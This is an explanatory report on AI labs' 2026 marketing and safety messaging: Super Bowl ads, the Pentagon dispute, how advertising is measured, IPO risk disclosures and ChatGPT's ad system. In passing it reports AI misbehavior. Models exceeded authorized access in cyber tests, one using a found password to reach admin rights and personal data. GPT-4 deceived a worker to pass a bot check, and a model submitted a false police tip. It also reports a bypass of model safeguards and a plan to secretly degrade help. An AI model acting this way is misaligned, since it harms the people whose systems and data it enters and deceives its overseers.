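Some viewers may have missed the point of the ads. PeakMetrics suggested that Anthropic's message worked for fewer viewers than OpenAI's because they had to know about the plan to put ads in ChatGPT. According to System1, about 20% of people who watch a Super Bowl ad to the end can't correctly name the brand.

### The Pentagon dispute

Three weeks after the game, Claude had a larger surge without a commercial. The US Department of Defense had demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, February 27, the department ended its contract with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the department (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in the US App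 Store.

Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on Reddit, X and Instagram, and some users posted guides to moving their accounts to Claude. Critics accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's stand before signing the deal. Altman replied that OpenAI's agreement contained the core protections Anthropic had asked for, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

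Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, a total of 107% in two days. Its daily active users in the country rose 12%, 5% and 8% on successive days, or 27% in total. On Monday, March 2, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The increases in downloads and users were much larger than the Super Bowl estimates of 32% and 11%. Those estimates come from a different firm, but the differences are large enough to be convincing.

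The timing also makes the cause clearer. Claude's downloads jumped on Friday, while ChatGPT's were still growing. On Saturday, the day Lee gives for OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT's downloads fell 13%. People uninstalled the app at nearly four times Friday's rate, and its one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. It is hard to think of another event that would have moved the two products in opposite directions on the same day.

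The damage to ChatGPT was smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. Sensor Tower published the percentage but not the number of people, and few users uninstall the app on a normal day, so even a fourfold increase may be a small share of the audience. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US on Sunday than on February 23. Website visits fell 17% over the same period, but February 23 was a Monday, and a product that people use at work normally gets fewer visits on a Sunday. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3% from that Sunday to the next day.

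Anthropic paid no media company for this attention, but it stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months. The Super Bowl campaign may also have helped by making Claude familiar to people who were now looking for an alternative. A new feature that let them import their stored details from another assistant may have helped too. Some people leaving ChatGPT also had a political motive, since posts urging people to quit cited Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting Trump.

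The Super Bowl's effect on Claude's chart position may already have worn off by then. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude had stayed in the top ten since the ads. But Lee reported that it climbed more than twenty places between February 22 and the end of the month, so it must have been outside the top twenty on February 22. The two reporters may have used different charts.

### Did the new users stay?

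Claude kept its first place for at least four days, through March 3, and its audience stayed far above its winter level for months. Epoch AI, a research organization, and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share naming Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. These estimates are imprecise because each survey included only about 50 to 90 Claude users, and the first survey came after the surge had begun. Of the ten services Epoch AI tested, only Claude showed a statistically significant upward trend, and it would not remain significant after a correction for running ten tests. The result still makes a quick collapse in Claude's use unlikely.

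Website traffic shows a similar pattern. The measurement firm Similarweb estimates that Claude had 203 million visits in January and 824 million in April, then held between 947 million and 969 million a month from May to August (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). But Comscore's count of American desktop conversations fell by more than 40% between April and June. Similarweb's figures are worldwide and include phones, so the surge may have faded somewhat in the United States, where the Pentagon dispute got the most attention, while use elsewhere made up the difference.

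Phone downloads followed a similar pattern. Claude had an estimated 16.6 million in July, compared with 77.8 million for ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese news report on data from the firm AppMagic. Claude's July total was 3.5% lower than in June but more than three times the 5 million that Appfigures had projected for February, the month of the Super Bowl. Spending in Claude's app rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July.

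None of these totals follows individual people. Similarweb's measure of retention comes closer. It shows that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. Similarweb's data end in August, so the latest group they could cover for a full six months joined in February, the month of the Super Bowl. That group also includes people who came for other reasons. If 45% of the 36,000 extra downloaders also stayed that long, each lasting user would have cost about $494.

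People who arrive because of a commercial or a boycott may be less likely to stay than people who were looking for a tool. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* attributes Claude's growth to developers and heavy users, who tend to stay longer. The rise in retention could therefore be due to a better product or a larger share of programmers among users, and not to advertising at all.

Payments are stronger evidence than visits that a company has won users. Indagari, a firm that analyzes card transactions, found that the number of Americans paying for Claude rose about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after the March spike, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The same article cites Sensor Tower's finding that ChatGPT still kept more of its new sign-ups than Claude did, though the gap was narrowing.

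ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on May 31, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Pearl (2026) in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. But it also passed a billion monthly users that May, as new users more than replaced the people who left during the boycott.

Similarweb also estimated that only 0.46% of visits to Claude's website came from paid traffic, meaning people who clicked on an ad. Rijo concluded that Anthropic had bought almost none of its audience, but the estimate leaves out anyone who saw a television commercial and then typed in Claude's address. Those people count as direct visitors, who accounted for 73.6% of visits. The 0.46% figure is good evidence that Anthropic did not depend on search ads, but it has almost no bearing on whether its Super Bowl advertising brought people to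 Claude.

### Why advertising is so hard to measure

Economists have had trouble answering this question even with randomized experiments. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analyzed 25 large online campaigns that showed ads to people at random, most of which reached millions. For the median campaign, the range of plausible returns was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often couldn't tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

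An ad campaign's return is hard to measure because ads cost little per person and purchases vary widely. In one of Lewis and Rao's illustrations, a retailer spends 14 cents per person on a campaign. The average person buys $7 worth of goods, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much purchases vary, is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a great deal. If half of each sale is profit, the ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to return 25%.

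A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups, one that sees the ads and one that doesn't:

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ d)²

σ is the standard deviation, d is the difference to detect, and 2.8 is the multiplier for the usual 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The retailer needs about 720,000 people in each group to tell a 35-cent effect from no effect. It needs 18 million in each group to tell a 25% return from breaking even, a difference of 7 cents.

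Similarly, if Anthropic's commercial caused 36,000 downloads among 125 million viewers, that is about one download for every 3,500 viewers. A survey of 2,000 people, the size of Epoch AI's larger waves, would include, on average, fewer than one of the people who downloaded because of the commercial.

The effect of television ads is also hard to measure because companies choose when and where to run them. They buy time when they have something new to sell, as Anthropic did, so sales often rise along with advertising whether or not the ads work. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman addressed this for 288 consumer brands by comparing neighboring places on opposite sides of the borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. For the typical brand, doubling its advertising raised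 sales by only about 1%, and more than 80% of brands would have earned more by advertising a little less. Most of the brands were familiar packaged goods. A product that many viewers have never heard of has more to gain from advertising, so the effect for Claude could well be larger.

Research on the Super Bowl is more encouraging for advertisers. Companies buy slots before they know which teams will play, and more people then watch in the teams' home cities, which creates something close to an experiment. *Super Returns to Super Bowl Ads?* (Stephens-Davidowitz, Varian and Smith, 2017) used this to find that a $3 million commercial for a film brought in about $8.4 million in extra ticket sales on the opening weekend. *Super Bowl Ads* (Hartmann and Klapper, 2018) also found gains for beer and soft drinks, but they were much smaller when a competing brand advertised too. At the 2026 Super Bowl,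 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all faced ads from competitors.

The same method could work for Claude. Seattle played New England in 2026, so a researcher could check whether downloads rose more in Seattle and Boston than in comparable cities. Boston would be the better test because so many people in Seattle work in software and might have rushed to try Opus 4.6 anyway.

### A regional experiment

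A lab could measure the incremental effect directly by advertising in some places and not others. The United States has about 210 local television markets. The lab would sort them into pairs with similar populations, similar past use of its assistant and similar numbers of software jobs, then toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets the ads. New models, price changes and national news would reach both groups, so they would largely cancel out. In an invented example, new accounts might look like this:

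| Markets | Month before | Campaign month | Increase | Still active six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ads | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 63,000 |
| Without ads | 100,000 | 130,000 | 30,000 | 58,500 |

Most of the Super Bowl figures come from before-and-after comparisons. In this case, 50,000 new accounts would be attributed to the ads by that method. But accounts also rose by 30,000 where there were no ads, so the ads added 20,000. If the campaign cost $4 million, each added account cost $200, rather than the $80 calculated from the before-and-after comparison.

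The last column matters more to the lab. Of the people who joined during the campaign month, only 4,500 more were still active in the markets with ads than in the markets without ads, so each lasting user cost about $889. The lab would also learn that the ads attracted people who were unusually likely to leave, which an average retention rate could not show. In the markets without ads, 45% of users stayed, but fewer than a quarter of the extra 20,000 did.

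Such tests are practical. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis switched off eBay's search ads in some American regions and left them on in others. They reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) that much of the spending went on people who would have bought anyway. Companies can also run regional ads during the Super Bowl, as Google did in 2025.

People in markets without the ads would still see clips of them on X and read about any quarrel they caused, so comparing markets with and without the ads would understate the campaign's effect. A test would therefore work better for billboards or ordinary television spots than for a commercial designed to start an argument. The labs would also have to run it, because they know where their new users live and whether they come back. Outsiders have only estimates, and 49,200 downloads a day across 210 markets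 averages about 234 each, so chance variation could hide a modest effect in any one city.

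## Why do labs advertise their caution, and do users reward it?

Claude's largest surge of 2026 followed Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use, so a lab can evidently win customers by limiting how its models are used. Caution is still an odd thing to advertise, because most companies avoid mentioning the harm their products could do, and few people can check whether an AI lab is as careful as it claims.

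### What a lab gains by looking careful

Labs need to stand out. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson describes the danger that models become interchangeable and that free ones, mostly from China, are good enough for most customers. A reputation takes longer to copy than a new feature, which a rival can match within months. Anthropic was already presenting Claude as a safe choice in its *Keep Thinking* campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025).

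Businesses care about safety partly because a company that puts an assistant in front of its customers gets the blame when the assistant goes wrong. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, credits Anthropic's safety-first image with assuring corporate buyers that its models carry less risk than competitors' do. That assurance is valuable to a lab that sells mainly to businesses. Large companies can also check a model more thoroughly than a consumer can, by testing it before signing and asking for a security audit, and they can write penalties into the contract.

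But a lab can also lose business by being cautious. Anthropic told investors its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A careful image also attracts staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic early in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. By September he had left and was warning publicly that AI could end humanity. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. Employees recruited this way may quit and speak out publicly if they feel let down.

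Finally, a reputation for safety makes it easier for a lab to defend decisions that suit its business. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping all users' data for 30 days, including data from business customers it had promised no retention. It said it needed the data to catch attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and would not train on it. Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build competing frontier models, arguing that other developers might lack adequate safeguards. It soon dropped the secrecy and had Fable openly pass such requests to an older model. Thompson calls the match between Anthropic's principles and its interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world," though he thinks its leaders believe what they say.

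### Cheap claims and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Nearly every lab will call itself trustworthy, so suppose that 95% of careful labs do and 90% of careless ones do. A buyer who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a lab was careful should raise that estimate only to about 51% after hearing the claim, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

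A costly signal is more informative because a careless company would find it too expensive to copy. Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Applied to an AI lab, the condition is:

cost to a careful lab < gain from being believed < cost to a careless lab

A car warranty is a credible signal of reliability because it costs the maker of reliable cars little and could ruin the maker of unreliable ones. If 60% of careful labs but only 10% of careless ones sent an equally demanding signal, a buyer who saw it would raise their estimate of the chance that the lab is careful from 50% to 86%.

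Expensive advertising doesn't by itself show that a lab is careful, since a Super Bowl slot costs a careless lab just as much. Phillip Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* (1974) that heavy advertising can still signal quality, because only a company whose customers come back will recover the expense. This reasoning works for restaurants but works badly for the safety of an AI assistant. Safety is a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge it even after using the product, so a careless lab's customers come back too.

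Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which put a large contract at risk, looks much more like a costly signal than anything on its billboards. The refusal also brought in a great many users. When the public rewards a sacrifice like this, the company loses less by making it, so even a careless company may decide to do the same.

A safety pledge is good evidence of caution only if the company keeps it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026 and promised only to match competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Heidy Khlaaf, chief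 AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Kaplan may be right, since a lab that stops alone might let a less careful one take the lead. Still, anyone who had chosen Claude because of the pledge learned that Anthropic could withdraw it.

### The "hard questions" campaign

On July 9, 2026, Anthropic launched a campaign about people's fears of AI. The main film, *There's Hope in Hard Questions*, runs for 90 seconds and aired extensively during the soccer World Cup, according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), a post by STALKR, which helped make the film. The agency was Mother London, whose Super Bowl work for Anthropic had won a Grand Prix at the Cannes advertising festival in June.

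The film opens on a burning house, then shows a facial-recognition system scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones. Over these images, members of the public ask whether anyone can trust AI, who will "hit the brakes" if necessary and what work will mean if most jobs disappear. About halfway through, the questions become hopeful. One speaker wonders whether AI could make her a better teacher and mother, and another asks whether it might cure diseases, according to Fast Company's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*.

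The campaign sends people to Anthropic's website *There’s hope in hard questions*, where they can listen to recorded questions and submit their own. In one recording, Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness, asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. The launch statement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), cites surveys of 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. In it, Anthropic also promises to report the specific actions it takes in response and to be clear about where it might fall short. That promise is the most valuable part of the campaign because outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps it, whereas a film that only asks questions makes no testable claim.

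Reactions to Anthropic's ad were mixed. Sam Altman wrote that he "thought this was satire." TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire': Sam Altman mocks Anthropic's latest AI ad* notes that he is hardly neutral and quotes YouTube comments ranging from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen." Hall (2026), in *Mother's new Anthropic ad*, a review for the advertising trade, called the film "pretty captivating" and scored it an 8. Fast Company's critic, Jeff Beer, thought many people found the ad's questions a bit hypocritical from a company that was itself advancing AI so quickly. Neither Anthropic nor Mother London answered his request for comment before he published.

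Gioino argues that the film was a mistake for a general audience because it linked Anthropic, and AI as a whole, with danger. She compares it with airline advertising, which by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work because any of these might make people think of a crash. The comparison is imperfect because air passengers don't need advertising to reassure them when governments certify aircraft and investigate every crash. Car buyers can look up crash-test results, and Volvo built its brand on safety. AI companies have no equally familiar public record to rely on, so staying silent might not reassure anyone.

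The film had no obvious effect on Claude's website visits or phone downloads, which both stayed roughly level from June to July. Anthropic may have cared more about public opinion than downloads, since it was already preparing to go public.

### Should a company use AI risk to improve its image?

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk who has worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, calls using AI risk to improve a company's image "seriously bad." His concern is reasonable because if people learn to hear warnings as advertising, they are likely to discount the next one, even when it comes from someone with nothing to sell.

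But a company that thinks its technology might be very dangerous would mislead people by advertising only the benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument on *60 Minutes* in 2025, comparing silence to the conduct of cigarette companies that knew of dangers and did not discuss them. In September 2026 he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. However, Anthropic could be candid without a cinematic film that ends with a slogan, by publishing the same questions and its answers.

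That August, Amodei gave a general reply to critics of his messaging. *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he was answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings were feeding a backlash against AI and especially against data centers. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" that went back decades. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" and wrote that only real achievements, such as curing cancer, would win people over. He wanted critics to focus on the industry's failure to deliver benefits, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing." This answers Baker fairly well but doesn't answer Bensinger, who objects to a company profiting from the warnings, whatever their tone.

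### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic describes the dangers of AI far more fully in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 than in its consumer campaign. The launch statement for "hard questions" mentions job loss, creative work and AI in the wrong hands, but not extinction or AI that escapes human control.

| Subject | What Anthropic told the public in July | What Anthropic told investors in October |
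|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | People wonder whether AI makes the world more dangerous | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Safeguards | The company invests in them to reduce misuse | They are "incomplete," and people have got around them |
| Control | A voice asks who will hit the brakes | Models are getting better at evading oversight, and human reviewers may not keep up |
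| Pace | The company will report on its progress | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |

The risk factors fill more than 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls them the wildest in the history of stock-market listings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also warned, as Nolan reported, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

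The length of a filing's risk factors section is a poor measure of a company's frankness, because lawyers add risk factors partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. Anthropic's section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but the section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety. He concludes that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

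The filing's key sentence supports him. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and it would be true even if Anthropic's leaders thought the concerns were foolish, which they don't. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Mills and Mowshowitz are judging the filing by different standards. It is startling compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say.

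The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than earlier warnings because Anthropic can be held legally liable for what it says there, whereas talk of extinction had been an easy way to stand out. Liability does discourage omissions and false statements, but it gives a company little reason to avoid listing too many risks. The prospectus's warning is therefore only modest evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is. The details about particular incidents are stronger evidence, because Anthropic would rather have had no such incidents to report.

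### Are the warnings themselves marketing?

A warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* reports that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging" and joked that Altman had used it to reach a $150 billion valuation, by saying that nobody should allow OpenAI to build its product. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar argument about extinction warnings. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings distract from present harms such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (excerpted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

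Quanta Magazine (2026) applies the charge to system cards, the reports that labs publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included a story in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI left out the prompts and help that people had given the model, which made it look more independent than it was. Quanta suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are better publicity than any advertising the companies could buy. Since 2026, California has required the largest developers to release safety reports with new models, but labs still choose how to tell the stories.

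The argument is at least as old as GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, built with about $50,000 of computing. In hindsight OpenAI overestimated the danger, but that doesn't show its warning was insincere. It had described the staged release from the start as an experiment, partly to develop habits useful for stronger models. Amodei was one of the model's creators, and Altman was chief executive for most of the staged release.

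The most prominent case of 2026 was Claude Mythos. On April 7, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and was too powerful for general release. It gave roughly 50 vetted partners access so they could repair their systems. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing," according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Entrepreneur reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of "regulatory capture." Regulatory capture is aimed at lawmakers rather than customers, since the company wants rules that burden its competitors.

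Independent testing gave Anthropic's warning some support and showed that the company had not made up the danger to sell the model. The British government's AI Security Institute called Mythos "a step up" on earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it took over in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

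Cynics had more reason for suspicion on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, eight days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in those safeguards. The next day someone published a way around them, and on June 12 the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, which forced Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. The shutdown was temporary, but the April warning, whether or not it was a sales pitch, had helped persuade the government to restrict the models.

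In October, as the share sale approached, Amodei's warnings also led Senator Bernie Moreno to accuse him of an "alarmist approach," according to Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

### How to tell a warning from a promotion

Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that many people in the field have been writing about extinction since the mid-2000s, long before there was a chatbot to sell. This makes it unlikely that marketing departments invented the fear. But a company can sincerely fear a danger and still exaggerate it or profit from that belief. It is more useful to ask whether the hope of publicity changed what a lab said or did.

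Knowing how much money a lab loses by holding a model back would help explain why it advertises its caution. Anthropic gave up two months of sales by keeping Mythos from the public, but it admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. If it lacked the chips to serve Mythos widely in April, it lost much less by waiting than it would have with enough chips. Records of its available computing at the time, and of what its managers expected to earn from a general release, would show how much it gave up.

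Internal messages would also help show why a lab withheld a model. The safety explanation is more plausible if the people who made the decision discussed test results and attackers than if they discussed press coverage. A lab could also state in advance which tests a model must pass before release, which would make it harder to change its mind when convenient.

Outsiders can already look at which dangers a lab publicizes. A lab that warns mainly out of concern should publicize embarrassing failures as readily as dangerous capabilities that sound impressive, such as breaking into a corporate network. Philadelphia police said that in July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, which is the kind of failure that only makes a model look bad. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary chatbot errors.

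### Do users care enough to pay?

In surveys, people say they are worried about AI. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Gioino cites a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept rising.

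These answers are weak evidence of which assistant people will choose. Someone who distrusts all AI companies equally has no reason to switch, and a respondent who favors strict rules gives up nothing by saying so.

Many users also don't know what they are choosing between. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024) and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems handled data limited users' understanding of the privacy risks. The sample is too small to establish how common such mistakes are, but it shows how a person can care about privacy and still fail to protect it.

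Choice experiments resemble real purchases more closely because people have to give something up. For *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022), Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary personal AI assistants that differed in price and other features. People valued an assistant that could explain its decisions, but a small price increase cancelled out that advantage. The choices were hypothetical, and people are often more generous with imaginary money than with their own. The experiment also didn't test protection from dangerous advice, which people might value more than explanations.

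Experiments with real money come mostly from research on privacy in other products:

| Study | Who took part | What they chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues (2011), *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* | Shoppers in a laboratory, using their own credit cards | Online stores with different prices and privacy practices | With clear privacy ratings in the search results, many paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase |
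| Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), *What Is Privacy Worth?* | About 350 shoppers at a mall | A $10 anonymous gift card or a $12 card linked to their name | 52% kept the anonymous card if they already had it, but only 10% gave up $2 to get it |

In the gift-card experiment, shoppers who started with the private card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started with the other card, even though the difference between the cards was $2 in both cases. An assistant's default settings may therefore protect more people than an option to pay for protection. The online shopping experiment suggests that people will pay a little for privacy when they can compare it at a glance. Someone choosing between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in an app store sees prices and star ratings, but no comparable score for safety.

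Users' choices between AI products give mixed evidence on whether they reward caution. DeepSeek's Chinese chatbot reached the top of the US App Store in January 2025, even though DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Claude reached the top a little over a year later, after the Pentagon dispute. Most people who switched to Claude then could do so for free, so the surge shows that many would switch over a company's conduct but doesn't show whether they would pay for it. The number of Americans paying for Claude also rose, but some of them probably wanted a better coding tool.

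Anthropic's 30-day data retention was a harder test because business customers had to give up some privacy to use Fable. Thompson wrote in June that the company would probably train on the data eventually if the change didn't drive away many customers. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the possible reasons for the slowdown, along with a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several other Claude models. The policy may have cost Anthropic some sales, but there was no sign of a mass departure.

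## How do ads inside chatbots work, and what have the labs promised?

In countries where OpenAI sells advertising, ChatGPT's free plan comes with ads. Users can remove them without paying, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Shoppers in the gift-card experiment faced a similar choice and tended to keep whichever card they already had.

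### One ad, from question to click

OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT to people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not to subscribers on its more expensive plans. It also doesn't show ads to users who have said they are under 18, or whom its software predicts are under 18 from clues such as the topics they discuss and the hours when they usually use ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also shows ads to people who haven't logged in. OpenAI made that change while advertisers were struggling to spend their budgets because ChatGPT showed too few ads, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users*. OpenAI has no account from which to predict a logged-out visitor's age, so a teenager could see these ads. It shows logged-out visitors only ads it considers appropriate for all audiences.

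OpenAI also doesn't allow ads beside chats about personal health, mental health or politics, but it does allow them beside a chat about a dinner party. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model built for the ad system then uses several turns of the conversation to infer what the woman wants, and an auction picks the ad. OpenAI runs this system separately from the model that writes her answer.

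The ad system always uses the current conversation, along with general details such as location and language. If the woman has personalization switched on, it can also use her past chats, her memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden. A question she asked last month about vegetarian cooking could affect the ad she sees tonight.

Advertisers can't buy an exact search phrase as they can on Google. They write "context hints," which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, and set the most they will pay. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click in its guide for businesses, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, and describes its auction there as "relevance-weighted, second-price." In the usual version of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

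price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance ÷ winner's relevance

In an invented example, a meal-kit company bids $3 and has a relevance score of 0.8, for a product of 2.4. A supermarket bids $5 but has a relevance score of only 0.4, for a product of 2.0. The meal-kit company wins with the lower bid and pays $2.50 per click.

ChatGPT sometimes shows ads that have little to do with the user's question. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, sent it 50,006 commercial questions on July 23, 2026. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that about one ad in seven was no closer to the question than an ad picked at random. A question about dating apps for serious relationships brought up an ad for a clothing retailer.

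The ad normally appears in a labelled box below the answer. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was also testing ads shown while ChatGPT is working (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). One version appears while ChatGPT creates an image and disappears when the image is ready. ChatGPT can't see the ads by default, but users can share one with it and ask about the product. Users can also message some advertisers through their ads, and those advertisers see the messages.

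OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases an ad produced. It doesn't give them users' conversations, names, email addresses or precise locations. But advertisers can put a tracking code in each ad's link, so a click can still reveal something about the user. For example, if a shop wrote one ad for people planning a wedding, it can guess that a visitor who arrives with that ad's code is planning one.

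Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI describes two tools, Pixel and Conversions API, as important for measuring results. Tools of this kind report what people do on an advertiser's site after seeing or clicking an ad, so OpenAI can learn about purchases made outside ChatGPT. Advertisers can also target "custom audiences," which on most advertising platforms include lists of existing customers that the advertiser supplies.

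Users have several ways to limit all this, but most of them change which ads appear without removing any:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off personalization | OpenAI stops using other chats, memories and ad history | Ads based on the current chat |
| Deletes ad data | OpenAI stops using the old data and erases it within about 30 days | Ads, and new data from future use |
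| Opens a Temporary Chat | No ads in that chat | Ads in ordinary chats |
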